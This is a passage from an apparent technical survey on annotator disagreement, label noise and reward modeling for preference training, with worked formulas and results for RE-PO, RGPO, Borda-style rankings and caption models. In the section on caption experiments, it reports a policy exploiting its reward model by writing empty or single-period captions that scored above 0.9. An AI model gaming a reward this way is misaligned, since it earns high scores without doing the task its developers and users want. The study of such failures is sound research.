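Training then uses w instead of 1 as the target. In ordinary DPO, the vote in this example would push the policy toward the annotator's choice with a strength of 1 - 0.2 = 0.80. In RE-PO, the strength is w - q, which is 0.49 for the first annotator and 0.17 for the second. The paper says that a very low w reverses the direction of training, but by its own formulas this happens only if the annotator's reliability is below 0.5. Above 0.5, a surprising vote has less influence but still pushes the policy toward the annotator's choice.

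Each annotator's new reliability is the average w of their labels. In practice, RE-PO moves the reliability a tenth of the way toward that average in each training batch. If the annotator's labels in a batch have an average w of 0.69, a reliability of 0.9 falls to about 0.88.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, using a separate reliability estimate for each of its 227 annotators. A language model then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. The length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model.

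The paper's headline gain, a 7.0-point rise in DPO's length-corrected win rate on Mistral, comes from other datasets, which don't identify annotators. RE-PO treated all the labels in those datasets as the work of one person, so the gain can't come from telling good annotators from bad ones. The 7.0-point rise was also the result with the best settings. With the other starting reliabilities and update speeds tested, the win rate rose by 1.6 to 4.9 points.

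*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents RGPO, which is closer to Dawid and Skene's method. RGPO estimates each annotator's confusion matrix over three possible answers (A, B or a tie) and drops every pair whose most likely correct answer is a tie. It then gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree.

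On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. Across two datasets, two base models, three training methods and three measures, RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results and slightly lowered the other four.

Part of RGPO's improvement may come from the pairs it drops. The share of ties in MultiPref was 29% under RGPO, compared with 12% under simple averaging. RGPO did better than a simpler filter that removed the pairs on which annotators felt least confident (38.3% against 36.1%). But Huang and colleagues did not test a filter that removed the same number of pairs based on disagreement alone, so the value of the reliability scores remains uncertain.

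Reliability scores also need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with very low scores in MultiPref had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Their scores for HelpSteer2 don't describe real people, because the dataset doesn't identify annotators and the researchers treated all the first labels as one person's work, all the second labels as another's, and so on.

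### When an unusual taste looks like an error

Both methods assume that each pair has a correct label. If most annotators value detail, one who consistently values brevity will keep choosing the "wrong" caption and receive a low reliability score.

Suppose half the pairs differ mainly in length, and in the other half, one caption has a factual error. An annotator always chooses the shorter caption in the first half, against the majority, and finds the error 90% of the time in the second. They match the majority on about 45% of all pairs. With a reliability of 0.45, each of their votes counts as weak evidence for the other caption, even on factual errors, where they are right 90% of the time.

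RE-PO can add to the problem because it relies partly on the policy to estimate how reliable annotators are. If the policy already favors long captions, it will give low probabilities to the choices of people who prefer short ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to incorrect labels.

Annotators differ in how often they dissent. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five people looked for unstated arguments in tweets. When the other four agreed, one annotator voted against them 1.4% of the time and another 16.5%. These differences were stable, but a stable dissenter might read the tweets differently or have misunderstood the task.

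Huang and colleagues reply that the label they infer is a statistical summary and need not be the objectively correct answer. That describes the label fairly, but an annotator who prefers brevity still loses influence.

A better solution is to estimate reliability within groups of annotators who make similar choices. People who prefer short captions would be compared with one another, and only the inconsistent ones would score poorly. MultiPref has an average of about 184 votes per annotator, which might be enough to find large groups but not small ones. Developers would also have to decide how much weight to give each group. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites MaxMin-RLHF, a method that optimizes for the worst-served group instead of the average. This protects minorities, but it could give a very small group a great deal of influence.

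Soft labels record the share of votes for each caption without scoring annotators' reliability, so they include careless votes. If 20% of annotators choose at random and 90% of the rest prefer caption A, the soft label for A is 0.82 instead of 0.90. Self-consistency checks could identify some of the careless annotators without penalizing those with unusual tastes.

### Dropping contested pairs

Some developers avoid these questions by removing pairs that annotators disagree on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a process with three annotators per pair that discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two votes out of three is 67%, so without ties, every remaining pair is unanimous.

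Three votes are too few to tell contested pairs from clear ones. For pairs like the market captions, with a p of 0.60, the filter would keep the 28% whose three votes are unanimous, and B would be the winner in 23% of those. For pairs with a p of 0.92, it would discard 22%, most of them because of a single dissenting vote.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested filtering with many more votes. People watched pairs of videos of a simulated walking figure and chose the better example of standing, walking or running. Each pair received 50 votes. The researchers then trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, 100 random pairs or the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement. In the table, a score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

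| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training the policy only on high-agreement pairs gave worse results than random selection on two tasks and about the same on the third. Training only on the lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst results on all three, so contested pairs aren't enough by themselves either. This is likely because the policy needs both obvious and subtle comparisons.

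The result may not apply to captions. The experiment covered only the first round of feedback, when the figure's movements were still mostly random. It also used 50 votes per pair, which makes the majority label fairly reliable even on close pairs. With three votes per pair, more of the contested pairs would be mislabeled, and removing them might help more.

Studies of language models have reached different conclusions. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, argue that ambiguous pairs can dominate DPO training and make the model generalize less well if the starting model is poorly aligned with human preferences. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labeling pairs whose predicted rewards are close produces better models. Its labels came from a simulated annotator, though, so it doesn't show what happens when people often get close pairs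 wrong.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest giving contested pairs less weight without removing them. In their chosen formula, with the scaling parameter set to 1, a pair with a 60-40 split among equally reliable annotators gets about 58% of the weight of a unanimous pair. Unscaled weights, which are close to zero for such pairs, gave a length-corrected win rate of 35.5%, no better than ordinary DPO. The unscaled weights were also lower overall, which may have weakened training.

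*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters when training a language model to be less toxic. Filtering out all but the unanimous items did worst, reducing the toxicity score by 0.039, compared with 0.158 for majority voting, 0.229 for averaging the ratings, and 0.242 for keeping every rating. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating leaves many more training examples than requiring a consensus.

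### Should disagreement be kept?

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement, even when doing so doesn't improve a model's performance, because this disagreement reflects the diversity of human values. ("Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself.) The paper recommends that developers recruit annotators who reflect the target population and publish each person's votes. HelpSteer2, for example, originally included only average scores but later added the individual ones.

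This is a strong argument for publishing the votes, since anyone who wants a majority label can still calculate it. It doesn't settle which captions a model should write, because a model that gives each reader one caption still has to select that caption, even if the dataset records every view.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) tries to measure what is lost when votes are reduced to a single winner. Twenty people in Malaysia judged chatbot responses to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three responses and three judges, who could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had majority approval, so choosing one winner would discard a response that most of the judges found acceptable.

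The researchers suggest that the discarded responses reflect different cultural or practical viewpoints. Some of the written explanations support this, but the 79% figure doesn't. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment had been an independent 65% chance, a majority would have accepted at least two responses on about 80% of prompts. The figure shows that people often find several responses acceptable, as they probably would with the two market captions, but not that their reasons differ.

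Keeping every vote also has a drawback, because some votes don't reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* therefore recommends methods that preserve disagreement only when it reflects genuine preferences.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to combine votes depends on why developers ask for them. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public. The table applies these roles to captions.

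| Role | Example question | Suitable annotators | Way to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this caption follow our style guide? | People trained on the guide | Majority, which the designers can overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | Does the photograph show two lamps? | People who can judge accurately | Majority or reliability weighting |
| Evidence about preferences | Which caption do our readers prefer? | A sample of readers | Share of votes |
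| Authority | Should captions guess people's ages? | A representative group | A procedure that people accept as fair |

Majority voting suits factual questions because the majority becomes more accurate as votes accumulate, provided that annotators make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. For preferences, developers want to know how the votes split. Coyne argues that a group's vote has authority only if the group is random or representative and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. Votes by ordinary crowdworkers rarely meet these conditions.

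A vote for the "better" caption mixes these roles, since it can depend on both the accuracy of the lamp count and the reader's taste. Coyne recommends separating questions of fact from questions of taste and handling them differently. Developers could estimate reliability from the factual questions alone and record the share of votes between accurate captions. The annotator who prefers short captions would lose influence over factual labels only by getting facts wrong, and their choices between accurate captions would count as much as anyone else's.

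## What a reward model learns from divided votes

A reward model turns annotators' labels into one score per caption. The same 60-40 split between two captions can produce a small or a large score gap, depending on whether the labels keep every vote or only the majority's choice. Random mistakes also change the gap. When annotators want different things, the highest score can go to a caption even though most of them prefer a different one.

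### Vote shares, majorities and random mistakes

Suppose a share q of the votes on a pair went to caption A, and let g be the score gap, r(A) - r(B). The average Bradley-Terry loss is

-q log σ(g) - (1 - q) log(1 - σ(g))

where σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(-g)) is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A. The loss is lowest when this prediction equals the vote share, which happens at

g = log(q/(1 - q))

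The reward gap that the model learns between two captions is the log-odds of the vote share, which is 0.41 for a 60-40 split. Training on each vote separately gives the same average loss as using 0.6 as a soft label, so both methods lead to the same gap.

A majority label replaces 0.6 with 1, so training treats the split as a unanimous vote and the loss keeps falling as g grows. In practice the gap stays finite, because the model scores many similar pairs with the same parameters and the majority sometimes goes the other way. As the previous section showed, the gap grows with the number of votes behind each label. With 65 votes per pair, it would be 2.9 instead of 0.41.

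Random mistakes shrink the gap. If annotators click the wrong caption with probability e, and p is the probability of choosing A without such mistakes, the observed probability is

e + (1 - 2e)p

With a true gap of 2, p is 0.88. At e = 0.1, the observed probability is 0.80 and the gap falls to 1.4.

| Votes for A without mistakes | Gap | Gap with 10% of votes flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
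| 88% | 1.99 | 1.41 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Flipped votes shrink the reward gap most when one caption is clearly better than the other. If a tenth of the votes are flipped, no reward gap can exceed 2.2, so a caption that mentions a fruit seller who isn't in the image loses by little more than one that is merely less complete.

Consistent annotator habits bias the reward model's scores. If 10% of votes always go to the longer caption, the longer of two equally good captions wins 55% of the votes, and the reward model scores it 0.2 higher.

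*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people disagree systematically, the distribution of their answers is a better training target than a single label. Tests on preferences partially support this. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on MultiPref with soft labels and with majority labels. On PPE-P, a separate set of human preferences, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. On RewardBench, whose pairs mostly have a clear winner, majority labels did better (0.194 against 0.209).

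### What a smaller gap does to the policy

When developers train a policy to earn high reward while staying close to the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting model's ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(g/β), where g is the reward gap between A and B and β is the weight on staying close. With β at 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the ratio by 7.4, and a gap of 1.4 multiplies it by 4.1. A smaller gap therefore leaves the policy closer to the starting model.

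Mistakes shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so developers can't simply undo the effect by lowering β. In the table, the gap for the 99% pair is 11 times the gap for the 60% pair when annotators make no mistakes, but only 6.5 times when they do. Lowering β to restore the pressure against invented objects would also push the policy harder toward the majority's taste.

Soft labels don't make the policy copy the annotators' split either. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, a 60-40 vote for A produces a policy that chooses A 98% of the time. With that starting model, the policy matches the votes only when β is 1.

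### When the majority's second choice wins

Random mistakes at a constant rate don't change which caption ranks first, but differences in what annotators value can. Suppose annotators rank the two market captions, A and B, and caption C, about the tiled floor. 60% care most about activity and rank them A, B, C, while the other 40% care about appearance and rank them B, C, A.

| Caption | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
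|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shoppers) | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (skylight) | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C (floor) | 0.4 | 0.0 | | 0.2 |

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first and predicts that only 42% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% do.

More votes would not help, because no three scores fit these preferences. A beats B and C by the same margin, so B and C would need equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C.

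Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. With hidden context, the fitted scores rank the options as the Borda count voting rule would, by average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO, which has no separate reward model, ranks responses the same way.

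Putting B first can be right. Suppose the 60% like A one point more than B, and the 40% like B three points more than A. B then has the higher average value. If the strengths are swapped, A has the higher average, but the votes are the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot leave out information that a minority badly needs. A caption model could similarly stop including the text on signs if most annotators found it tedious, even though blind readers rely on it.

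The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if annotators' deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every caption and are independent between captions. The first condition is doubtful, since a caption about the mood of a scene probably divides people more than a plain list of objects.

The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. In the market example, A ranks first once annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Shirali and colleagues emphasize that this dependence remains even with infinite data.

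They also warn that Borda count can favor mediocre options. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries rank first despite having the lowest average value, but they beat each of the others by only 50.3% to 49.7%.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer the floor to the skylight, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would come first. Crowdworkers who see isolated pairs are unlikely to coordinate like this, but an organized group could.

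Knowing who cast each vote helps. Shirali and colleagues derive a correction to DPO that only requires pairing each vote with another by the same person. These pairs make it possible to estimate how much people's preferences vary.

### Decisive scores for contested pairs

If a reward model learned vote shares well, its score gaps would be small for contested pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner, unless every annotator chose a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

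The identified causes of disagreement fall under four headings: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. In HelpSteer2, the amount of detail played a part in 44% of the disagreements examined, formatting in 32%, and errors in 24%, a larger share for errors than in MultiPref.

Standard reward models were nearly as decisive on diverging pairs as on the rest. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 points apart on diverging pairs, and 1.34 points apart on diverging pairs where annotators had strong preferences in both directions. Similarly, language models acting as judges named a winner on 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73% of the pairs with an agreed winner.

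Keeping every vote lowered a Bradley-Terry model's average confidence on MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner from 0.79 to 0.67, as the formula predicts, but the model's reward gaps still didn't show which pairs were contested. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2.

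This is consistent with the log-odds formula, which gives the best gap for a pair whose vote share is known. On new pairs, the model has to predict from the text how people would vote, and it apparently had not learned to. A small gap can also mean either that people are divided or that everyone finds the responses equally good. If the test counted agreed ties as uncontested, this ambiguity could explain some of the scores below 0.5.

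### Scores with a mean and a spread

To separate these two meanings, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that predicts two numbers for each response: the mean μ of its value across hidden contexts and the standard deviation s. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred) = Φ((μ(A) - μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Two dull captions can have equal means and small spreads, while the skylight caption can have a large spread because some people love it and others don't care for it.

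The formula resembles the earlier model of a single vote, but it treats the two captions' values as independent. Two similar captions about the skylight would both have large spreads, which would move the predicted vote closer to an even split. But someone who likes one caption probably likes the other, and everyone might agree that one is slightly better written. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues add a correlation between the two values during training.

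Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a dataset in which some annotators judged how helpful responses were and others judged how harmless they were. They estimated that the text explained 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. A developer merging caption datasets with different instructions could run the same check.

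The version by Zhang and colleagues identified contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted votes about as accurately as Bradley-Terry. A model that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These are improvements, but a developer using such a model to find contested captions would still make many mistakes.

### Why comparisons don't determine the spread

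Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons cannot determine the mean and spread uniquely. As with Bradley-Terry scores, adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted votes unchanged. In this model, doubling every mean and every spread also leaves them unchanged. For example, means of 1.0 and 0.6 with spreads of 0.5 predict the same votes as means of 2.0 and 1.2 with spreads of 1.0.

The problem is worse for captions because annotators usually compare captions of the same image. The constant and the scale can then differ from image to image without changing any prediction, so a market caption with a spread of 1 isn't necessarily more divisive than a mountain caption with a spread of 0.5. The votes don't limit this freedom, although the smoothness of the neural network does in practice.

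The solution that Fang and colleagues propose is to add two questions about each response, asking whether its value exceeds a low threshold, τ₁, and a high one, τ₂. If shares q₁ and q₂ of people answer yes, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then

s = (τ₂ - τ₁)/(z₁ - z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, let the thresholds be 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent". If 84% of readers call a caption acceptable and 50% call it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and the spread are both 1. If 98% call another caption acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean is also 1, but its spread is only about 0.5.

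These anchor labels came from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training combines the loss on them with the loss on vote shares. The table shows percent accuracy for models built on a small Llama model.

| Training data and test | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority labels | Mean and spread | Mean and spread with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
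| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 83.8 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 61.4 |

Predicting a spread gave no consistent advantage without anchors. With them, accuracy on RewardBench rose considerably, but the gains on human preferences were small or absent. The anchors also weakened the strong correlation between predicted means and spreads, which suggests that the two had begun to measure different things.

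However, the anchors may have helped because they bring in the judgment of a stronger model, which none of the baselines received. A fairer test would give the same labels to a Bradley-Terry model.

It is also unclear whether the spread now measures human disagreement. An outside model gave each response one score, and that score determined both anchor labels. No group of people gave different answers about the same response, so part of the predicted spread may reflect how hard it was to predict the outside model's scores.

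Developers could instead collect anchors from people. Levinboim and colleagues' yes/no ratings of whether a caption is good could supply one threshold. Asking similar annotators a second question with a higher standard would provide the other.

### Distributions with several peaks

A mean and a spread describe one central group with people on either side, so they can't distinguish an audience that mostly finds a caption average from one in which half love it and half hate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a categorical model, which assigns a probability to each of several possible values and so can show two peaks.

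Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, go further by assuming no fixed shape for the reward distribution. Their model starts from random noise and repeatedly refines it into a possible reward, so running it many times on one response produces a distribution. As motivation, they report that the ratings of 28% of HelpSteer2 responses form separate clusters.

This figure is weak evidence of distinct groups, since each response has only a few ratings. Suppose five possible scores have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a distribution with a single peak. Three ratings drawn from it would still leave an unused score between two used ones 40% of the time. The model predicted several peaks for 63% of responses that had both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those on which annotators nearly agreed.

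*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead trains several reward models together. If 60% of annotators prefer caption A to caption B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. Each reward model can then train its own policy, so one policy might write about the shoppers and another about the skylight.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* reports that two to four reward models together matched vote shares on held-out prompts better than any single model that always picks a winner. That is a weak comparison, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60% vote share. The main advantage of several models is that they can produce different captions.

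They don't necessarily correspond to real groups of annotators. If every pair among three captions splits evenly, half the annotators might rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A. Or half might rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both cases produce the same vote shares, but B is everyone's second choice in the first and A is in the second.

### How much noise is in public datasets?

These methods would be less necessary if most disagreement were error. Researchers often estimate the error rate by checking labels against a model's predictions, but a label can contradict even a perfect model without being wrong. On pairs like the market captions, 40% of the votes would do so.

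Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of chatbot responses, with the scores of eight reward models. All eight models disagreed with the same 7% of the labels, and five to seven of them disagreed with another 19%.

The researchers then had three people judge 40 pairs from each level of agreement. When all eight models disagreed with a label and the new majority did too, they attributed 64% of the cases to a labeling mistake. In one, the original annotator had preferred the suggestion to ask a dog what it wanted for Christmas over a list of dog presents. But among pairs on which the three people disagreed with one another, only 2% of the problems were mistakes. Most came from subjective questions, different criteria or different standards.

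If the sample is representative, the mistakes that all eight models caught make up at most about 4.6% of the dataset (64% of 7.1%). The dataset may contain other mistakes that some or all of the models missed.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher "estimated noise ratio" of 39% for the same dataset, and between 1.4% and 48% for other datasets. These estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are unlikely according to a model's predictions. The paper describes the flagged samples only as potentially noisy.

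The 39% may partly reflect the researchers' method, which scores each response separately, whereas the original annotators compared two. A response that beat a terrible one can be worse than a response that lost to an excellent one, so a model that is given only one response at a time may rate correct labels as implausible. The same could happen with captions.

Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck labels that contradict all the models. This is safer than flipping the labels automatically, especially for captions, since several reward models could share a bias toward long descriptions and all score a good short one too low.

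### From text to captions

The formulas in this section apply to any choice between two options, including two captions. But the experiments all used text responses, and some of the disagreements they cover would rarely arise with captions. For example, 20% of the MultiPref cases that Zhang and colleagues examined involved disagreement over which of two refusals was better.

The benefits carry over only if a reward model can identify what divides people about a particular image and its captions, which requires interpreting the image accurately. A model that misses the skylight may treat caption B as a hallucination, or give it a large spread because of uncertainty about whether the skylight exists, and neither result reflects annotators' tastes.

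The training data must also contain enough information about disagreement, and checking the predictions requires several votes on the same pair. Researchers could use the PASCAL-50S votes from annotators who saw the image to test whether a caption reward model's predictions match the vote shares on pairs with two correct captions. They should report results for pairs with a wrong caption separately, because a model could predict those votes well just by detecting the error.

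## What happens to caption models trained on these rewards

A reward model that predicts votes accurately can still be a poor guide for training a caption model. Training makes high-scoring captions more common, and these can include strange captions unlike any that annotators judged. This problem was severe in an early captioning experiment.

### Actual ratings and predicted ratings

In *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback*, Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues (2019) started with a model trained on about 3.3 million web images and captions, then trained it further on Caption-Quality, the yes/no ratings described earlier. They used about 130,000 machine-written captions, each scored by averaging ten people's ratings.

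After each sampled caption c, the training method (policy gradient) changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(r(c) - b) × ∇ log π(c)

Here r(c) is the caption's rating, b is a baseline such as the average rating, and ∇ log π(c) is the direction that makes the caption more likely. Training makes captions rated above the baseline more likely and those rated below it less likely. If b is 0.7, "flowers for sale at the market", rated 1.0, would gain probability, and "plants for sale at the local market", rated 0.625, would lose some.

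Because a policy can write captions nobody has rated, the researchers tried two training methods. In the first, the policy wrote its own captions, and a separate model predicted their ratings. On test captions, the predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.52 with people's ratings. In the second, the policy learned only from captions in the dataset, using their actual ratings and a correction for how likely the policy was to write each one. Both policies also kept training on the original web captions, which limited how far they could drift.

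Different people then judged captions for 1,000 new images. Six people said whether each caption was good. In a separate test, three people compared each caption with the starting model's caption. The table gives the average result of these comparisons, with "slightly better" counted as 50 and "much better" as 100.

| Model | Judged good | Informativeness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
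| Starting model | 66.2% | | | |
| Trained on well-rated captions as extra examples | 66.7% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Trained on predicted ratings | 66.0% | -0.3 | -0.4 | 0.1 |
| Trained on actual ratings | 68.4% | 7.5 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Only the policy trained on actual ratings clearly improved. Low ratings seem to have mattered, because adding well-rated captions as ordinary training examples changed little. More than half of the resulting model's captions were identical to the starting model's, compared with under 16% for the policy trained on actual ratings.

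When Sharma and colleagues gave the predicted ratings much more weight, the policy ended up writing the same caption for every image. These captions were malformed, such as an empty string or a single period, but the rating model scored them above 0.9. The researchers attribute the high scores to poor generalization, since the rating model had never seen captions like these in training.

Both policies relied on the same human ratings, so the failure is not evidence about label noise. Averaging ten votes removes nine-tenths of the variance that comes from who happens to vote. But the update is proportional to the rating, so a single vote would push the policy in the same direction on average, only less steadily. The experiment had no policy trained on single votes, so it can't show how much the averaging helped.

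The annotators also decide what counts as a good caption. In the paper's examples, the improved policy often corrected arbitrary qualifiers, such as "half" in "half marathon" and "most beautiful" for a flower. These corrections would be welcome to readers who need accuracy, but they reflect what this group of annotators considered good.

### Giving the reward model more facts

Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF, a vision-language model, on 10,000 comparisons. Annotators judged helpfulness only when two responses tied on hallucinations, so they didn't have to decide how much extra detail can make up for an error. This removes one source of disagreement, but annotators can still disagree about which of two accurate captions is better.

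In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's responses. Both had started as copies of the same fine-tuned model, so the reward model was also poor at interpreting images. Sun and colleagues doubted that more votes would necessarily fix this. Instead, during training and when scoring the policy, they gave the reward model five human captions for each COCO image and three written explanations for some of the other questions. The preference labels stayed the same.

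They also penalized long responses and wrong answers to questions with a known answer. Trained policies tended to write longer responses, and these contained more hallucinations.

On a benchmark where GPT-4 rates responses relative to its own text-only answers, the smaller model's overall score rose from 86.3 before this training to 94.1 after it. Its score for detailed description, the part closest to captioning, rose from 74.6 to 79.0, and its score for complex reasoning rose from 95.0 to 109.5. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the preferences, the added facts and the penalties. It also can't measure the value of more reliable labels, because the added facts gave the reward model more information but didn't change how people voted.

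The added facts also reflect a choice about what to mention. Five human captions of the market alley can easily all leave out the skylight, and a reward model that relies on them could then treat a true statement about the skylight as a hallucination.

The trained model could also still say too much. When asked where a photograph with the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas" was taken, it answered that this was the baggage claim at George Bush Intercontinental Airport. The paper presents this as a more helpful answer, but the reference answer it gives is only that the photograph shows an airport in Houston.

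### Plentiful votes on a matter of taste

The New Yorker's weekly caption contest shows what preference training can do when votes are plentiful but tastes vary widely. Readers submit thousands of captions for each cartoon, and other readers rate them unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released over 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 contests in *Humor in AI*. The top 5% of captions average 821 ratings each, because the website shows promising captions more often.

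To make preference pairs, the researchers kept only those in which the average ratings were far enough apart:

average(A) - average(B) ≥ 3 × √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

SE is the standard error, the uncertainty in each average. (The paper says "standard deviation", but individual ratings vary so much on a three-point scale that hardly any pair could pass the test if it meant theirs.)

This rule makes the crowd's average preference nearly certain but leaves a lot of disagreement between individual raters. Suppose 10% of people find caption A funny and 20% find it somewhat funny, compared with 5% and 10% for caption B. The average ratings are 1.4 and 1.2. With 400 ratings for A and 100 for B, the required gap is 0.18, so the pair qualifies with a gap of 0.2. But if one random person rated A and another rated B, A would get the higher rating only 26.5% of the time. B would get it 11.5% of the time,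 and the other 62% would be ties.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed new crowdworkers one caption from a contest's top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. The workers picked the higher-ranked caption only 61% of the time, even though the rankings were based on many votes. When comparing groups of ten captions, a former cartoon editor of the magazine picked the higher-ranked group 94% of the time, while crowdworkers did so about 57% of the time. Some people can evidently predict the crowd's average taste much better than a typical member of the crowd can.

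The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, to write captions from text descriptions of the cartoons. For each of 91 new cartoons, GPT-4 models compared ten of Mistral's captions with ten human captions from the middle of the ranking. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Mistral's captions won when the judge considered all ten captions from each side or only the best one from each. Best-of-N means generating several captions and keeping the ones that the reward model scores highest.

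| Method | All ten captions | Best caption | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 25.8 | 12.6 | 0.53 |
| Imitating human captions | 14.3 | 8.2 | 0.58 |
| Best-of-N | 35.7 | 10.4 | 0.49 |
| RLHF | 24.7 | 13.2 | 0.60 |
| DPO | 31.3 | 30.2 | 0.71 |

RLHF raised the captions' reward model scores without making them funnier than the untrained model's captions. The researchers suspect that the reward model ranks ordinary captions well but misjudges the unusual ones that training produces. DPO avoids this problem because it learns only from the captions in the dataset, and it did much better on the best caption.

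DPO's captions were also the most varied in the table, although less varied than human ones (0.75). Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contains many different winning captions for each cartoon. If so, developers of descriptive captions could preserve variety by collecting several preferred captions per image, some about the shoppers and some about the skylight.

These results are for joke captions, which aren't meant to describe an image accurately. The GPT-4 judges also identified the higher-ranked group of human captions only 70% to 78% of the time. Every method used the same kind of carefully filtered pairs, so the study doesn't show how noisier votes would have affected the results.

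### How well automatic judges match human votes

Many developers replace human votes with an automatic metric or a vision-language model judge. Cheng and colleagues used the CapArena votes to test both on detailed captions. They measured how often each judge gave the same answer as the human annotator, including ties. Then they replaced all the human votes with the judge's answers and checked whether the captioning models still ranked in the same order.

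| Judge | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, closest models | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 0.683 | 0.620 | |
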